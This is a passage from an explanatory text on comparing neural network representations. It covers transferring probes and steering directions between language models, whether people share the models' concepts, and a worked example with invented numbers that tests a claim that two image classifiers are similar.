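where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much networks that fit the same explanation can differ. For a vague explanation, such as "it uses grammar", many different networks fit and $\kappa$ is large. The bound then allows the explanations to be far apart even if the representations are identical. Both distances also refer to one task and its inputs, so two networks that follow the same procedure on these sentences could follow different ones elsewhere.

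### Moving interpretability tools between models

If two models share enough structure, an interpretability tool developed on one could work on the other, which would save researchers much of the effort of studying each new model. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations (unrelated to a probe set). Another is a steering direction, which researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

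Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used ordinary web text to fit linear maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained a probe on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and applied it to the mapped activations of a 160-million-parameter model. On average across eight classification datasets not used to fit the map, this probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

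Steering was less reliable. Chen and colleagues mapped directions that make a Gemma model reply in a particular language. The mapped directions worked about as well as the target model's own for some languages but hardly worked for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages.

They found a similar split among features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's activations. Features that track sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, mostly transferred. Features that track meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. The average can therefore be good even when the particular feature someone needs transferred badly.

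*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports a stricter test on one model from each of three families, LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between the models on neutral text, froze them, and used them to transfer probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The mapped probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The mapped steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

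The two tools have to be mapped differently. If $h_B\approx M h_A+b$ maps model A's activations to model B's, a steering direction $\delta$ becomes $M\delta$. A probe with weights $w$ needs a map in the other direction, $h_A\approx N h_B+c$, because

$$w^{\top}h_A\approx (N^{\top}w)^{\top}h_B+w^{\top}c,$$

so its weights become $N^{\top}w$.

Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best for changing it. Suppose true statements raise two units by 1 each on average, but the second unit has nine times as much unrelated variance, independent of the first unit's. The best linear probe then gives the second unit only a ninth of the first unit's weight, while the direction given by the difference between the averages for true and false statements weights both equally. If later layers rely mainly on the second unit, adding the probe's direction will have little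 effect. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the best truthfulness probe's direction changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference between averages did, at the same level of disruption to unrelated text.

These results suggest, but do not establish, that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. The maps explained 13–47% of the variance on the concept texts, compared with 48–70% on neutral text, and this poorer fit may account for part of the loss in steering. The probes' losses also look smaller because their scores were close to the maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65–79% and did better than steering in nine of the 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive under the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

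*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids fitting a map. It describes each input by the angles between the input's activations and those of several hundred reference inputs, called anchors. This gives the same number of coordinates for every model, so a probe trained on one model can run unchanged on another. The table compares transferred probes with probes trained on the target model, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

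| What the probe predicts | Target models | Trained on the target | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | Four models, each held out in turn | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| Whether a reply is unsafe (BeaverTails) | Six models, each held out in turn | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| The true answer of two (TruthfulQA) | Six models, each held out in turn | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | GPT-OSS-20B | 78.5–78.7 | 52.4–53.1 |

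In the last row, transfer clearly failed because GPT-OSS contained information about whether its solution would be correct, but the transferred probe couldn't extract it. Yet probes for the right answers to trivia questions transferred to the same model with a score of 94.4. Successful transfer for one property therefore doesn't reliably predict transfer for another, and neither does any single similarity score for the pair of models.

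The loss on TruthfulQA came mostly from one small model that got many of the questions wrong. This may be because the transferred probe mainly detects which answer the model is about to give. That would predict the true answer only in an accurate model.

Bakker and Louizos also changed the model and the dataset at the same time. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems scored 70.5 on another model solving GSM8K problems, while an ordinary probe kept on its original model scored 63.0. Probes for unsafe replies scored only 65.1 when transferred from BeaverTails to real conversations, but 79.6 in the other direction. The real conversations were further from the anchors, which suggests that anchors, like fitted maps, work less well on inputs unlike the ones used to make them.

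*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a theoretical condition under which a probe transferred between two models has a small error. The models' scores for a bank of concepts must match closely after the best linear adjustment, and the bank must be varied enough to determine that adjustment reliably. Large probe weights magnify any error. A bank in which two concepts always occur together would be a poor basis for transfer to inputs where they occur separately.

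### Whether people share the models' concepts

Some researchers hope that networks will converge on concepts that people also have, which would make the networks easier to understand and control. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the "Universality of Learned Concepts" as the claim that all sufficiently large neural systems develop universal concepts and mechanisms, perhaps only if they share data or a task. If this is true, mismatches between human and machine concepts should become less serious as models grow.

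Similarity between two networks is only indirect evidence that people share their concepts. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a concept in a network may have no natural human description and still be a coherent unit that the network reuses. Two networks could share such a concept and represent inputs very similarly, but the similarity wouldn't help a person understand either one.

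*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) predicts that even concepts people and machines seem to share would differ on careful inspection. Feather and colleagues' metamers are consistent with this prediction, since people couldn't recognise many images that deep layers represented the same way as natural images. Fitting a model to human judgements on ordinary images is a weak test of whether the concepts match, because fitting can hide differences between the original representations.

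### A procedure for comparing two models

A better way to compare models is to start with a specific claim and try to refute it. The following example uses two hypothetical image classifiers, A and B, and invented numbers.

The researcher first states the claim, the range of inputs it covers and the standard for success. Here the claim is that, in photographs with any background, both models recognise water birds by their bodies and use this to label them. To pass, the two models must score at least 80% on a similarity scale where untrained networks score 0% and retrainings of the same model score 100%. A probe transferred from model A to model B must also keep at least 80% of the above-chance performance of a probe trained on B.

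The researcher then chooses three probe sets of 2,000 photographs each, so that differences in size can't affect the scores. One set contains many kinds of objects, one contains only birds on their usual backgrounds, and one contains birds on randomly assigned backgrounds. If $s$ is the CKA between A and B, $u$ the CKA between untrained networks, and $r$ the average CKA between retrainings of the same model, the relative similarity is

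$$\frac{s-u}{r-u}.$$

| Invented results | A and B | Untrained networks | Retrainings of the same model | Relative similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of objects | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Birds, usual backgrounds | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Birds, random backgrounds | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The models are much less alike among birds than retrainings of the same model are, and on random backgrounds they are hardly more alike than untrained networks. A study that used only the first set would still have reported a CKA of 0.88 and called them similar.

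Next, the researcher fits a map between the models on the photographs of many objects and freezes it. The researcher then trains a probe for water birds on A and uses the map to apply it to B. On the usual backgrounds, this transferred probe scores 0.95, compared with 0.97 for B's own probe. On random backgrounds, it scores 0.58, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on B with such images. The transferred probe therefore keeps 96% of the B-trained probe's above-chance performance on the usual backgrounds but only 19% on random ones.

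Refitting the map on half of the random-background photographs and testing on the other half raises the score to 0.90, so B does contain information about the birds' bodies. The frozen map didn't capture this information because bodies and backgrounds nearly always matched in the photographs used to fit the map. The higher score is evidence that the models share information, but not that the original map works on any background.

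To test what each model uses to assign labels, the researcher shifts the activations from the water-bird average towards the land-bird average, once along the direction for bodies and once along the direction for backgrounds. The researcher sizes the two shifts so that they disturb the labels of unrelated photographs equally. In A, the body shift changes 71% of the labels and the background shift changes 6%. In B, the body shift changes 14% and the background shift changes 66%. A shift along a random direction changes 3% in both models.

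Both models encode information about birds' bodies, but A mainly uses the body and B mainly uses the background. They don't share a procedure, and they will often classify a duck in a forest differently, so they don't share the concept either. The original claim is false. If the models had passed every test, the claim would hold for photographs like these but would remain untested for drawings.
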